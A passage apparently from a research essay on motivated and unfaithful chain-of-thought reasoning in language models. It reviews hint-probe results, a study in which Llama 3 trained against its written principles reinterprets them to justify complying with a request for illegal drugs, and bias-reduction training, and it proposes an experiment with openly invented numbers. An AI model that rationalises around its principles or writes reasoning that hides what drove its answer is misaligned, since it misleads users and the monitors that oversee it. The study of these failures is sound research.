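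The probes could also recover the hinted option from the final activations of Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B more than 86% of the time, even in chains of thought that didn't mention the hint. In one test on Qwen, accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell in the middle to nearly the 25% expected by chance, and rose to 95% at the end. The model seems to represent the hint again as it reaches an answer. But the hint was recoverable even when the model didn't follow it, so finding it in the activations doesn't show that the model used it.

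The label "motivated" is also broader here than in psychology. It covers both a model that twisted the facts and one that reasonably took an expert's opinion as evidence but failed to say so. Models probably follow hints more readily on questions they find hard, so the early probes may partly be detecting uncertainty. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features the probes rely on. A probe for epistemic style would need labels based on how the reply treated the evidence.

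### Bending principles to fit a trained preference

Training can favour a conclusion too. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to prefer one kind of response, then gave it a "constitution", a short list of written principles that favoured the opposite. There were five settings, named after the test set or the choice the principles asked for:

| Setting | What training rewarded | What the principles favoured |
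|---|---|---|
| **HarmBench** | Complying with harmful requests | Avoiding harm |
| **Risky** | The safe option | The option with the highest possible payoff |
| **Safe** | The risky option | The option with the most predictable result |
| **Now** | A larger reward later | An immediate reward |
| **Later** | An immediate reward | The greatest long-term benefit |

Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the principles less and less, and increasingly reinterpreted them to justify their behavior. One request was for a way to obtain illegal drugs without getting caught. After one round of training, the model called the request harmful and offered information about the dangers of drugs. After four rounds, the model reasoned that the request didn't directly violate the principle of harmlessness because it didn't explicitly promote harm to any person or group, and planned an overview of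 ways to buy drugs.

In another example, the principles favoured long-term benefit, but the model chose the immediate reward. It misread the principle of helpfulness as supporting this choice and dismissed the later reward with "I may not even need it in a year".

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the scores rose during training. As a check, one researcher also scored 50 replies from the Later setting. The two scores were identical for 27 replies and within one point for 46. This is good agreement, but only one person checked the scores, and only in one setting.

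The prompt is a more serious problem. In the four settings about choices, it had the model state what it wanted to do, then work through the principles and say how each supported that choice. If the choice was in tension with the principles, the model was to "explain how your choice actually fulfills them". This is close to a request for motivated reasoning. A model whose preference agreed with the principles before training would have had nothing to explain away, but once training had reversed that preference, it would have had to bend the principles just to follow the instructions.

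Howe and Carroll also tried a stricter prompt that told the model to apply the principles without first stating a preference. The models obeyed more often, but motivated reasoning still usually increased with training, if less smoothly. The results with this prompt are better evidence that a trained preference can cause motivated reasoning by itself.

Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. A chain of thought can accurately record a biased process, or present a fair argument that played no part in the answer. Motivated reasoning can also mislead smaller models that check a model's behaviour.

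The principles contained no twisted arguments for the models to copy, and some models twisted their arguments to defend risk while others did so to defend safety. The trained preference therefore explains the twisting better than the wording of the principles does. A model may also reason badly about a careful text because the text conflicts with its training.

### Telling copied from induced reasoning

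A result from Chua and colleagues suggests that training affects copying and inducement differently. They trained GPT-3.5 to reason as though a user had not suggested an answer. This reduced the effect of such suggestions from 23 percentage points to 3, and the average effect of eight other biases from 43 points to 27. But the effect of an inserted argument for a wrong answer fell only from 67 points to 59. Chua and colleagues suggest that the model copies flawed steps from the argument, whereas most of the other cues just anchor it to an answer.

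This is plausible, but an argument may also persuade a model without the model copying its steps. The training made almost no difference to a bias toward answers in a particular position, even though the prompt in that case contained no argument to copy. So a bias can persist through this kind of training without being due to copying.

Inducement complicates the crossed experiment, which compares careful and motivated texts for the same conclusion. If the motivated text pushes the model harder toward that conclusion, the model may build a more one-sided case without copying the text's style. It would help to test two other kinds of context separately, a careful text that favours a conclusion on the test question and a badly reasoned text unrelated to that question.

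Suppose the test question asks whether the bus lane shortened journeys and supplies ten mixed findings. The score is the share of contrary findings that the model explains away. The numbers are invented:

| What the model reads first | Share explained away |
|---|---|
| **Neutral text** | 0.10 |
| **Careful article against the bus lane** | 0.18 |
| **Motivated article about who wrote an old song** | 0.16 |
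| **Motivated article against the bus lane** | 0.30 |

The careful article raises the share by 0.08, and this increase must be induced because the article contains no bad reasoning. The article about the song gives the model no reason to favour either answer about the bus lane, so the 0.06 increase it produces is evidence of copying. An experimenter who compared only the two articles about the bus lane would find a difference of 0.12 and might attribute all of it to copying.

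If the two effects simply added up, the last share would be 0.24. The remaining 0.06 could mean that models copy a style more readily when the topic is the same, or that the motivated article was more persuasive. To tell which, the experimenter could measure how far each article shifts the model's answer in separate conversations, then choose pairs of articles that shift it equally.

The suspicious article about vaccines would be a poor choice for the unrelated article, because its claim that companies buy trials might also be a reason to doubt a council's studies. An article about a dispute over a song gives no such reason, as long as it doesn't accuse officials or researchers in general.

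The careful article may also understate inducement, because its style could make the model more careful while its conclusion biases it toward the suggested answer. Adding a bare assertion, such as the professor's opinion, would show the effect of a conclusion on its own.

The chain of thought isn't a reliable explanation of the result. A model may pick up the song article's habits without mentioning the article, or even after saying it will ignore it. The experimenter could use the method from *Thought Branches*, taking the first half of a chain of thought written after the song article, attaching it to the bus lane question without the article, and letting the model continue. If the model kept explaining findings away, the written reasoning would be enough to sustain the habit. If it stopped, the habit would depend on having the article in the context.
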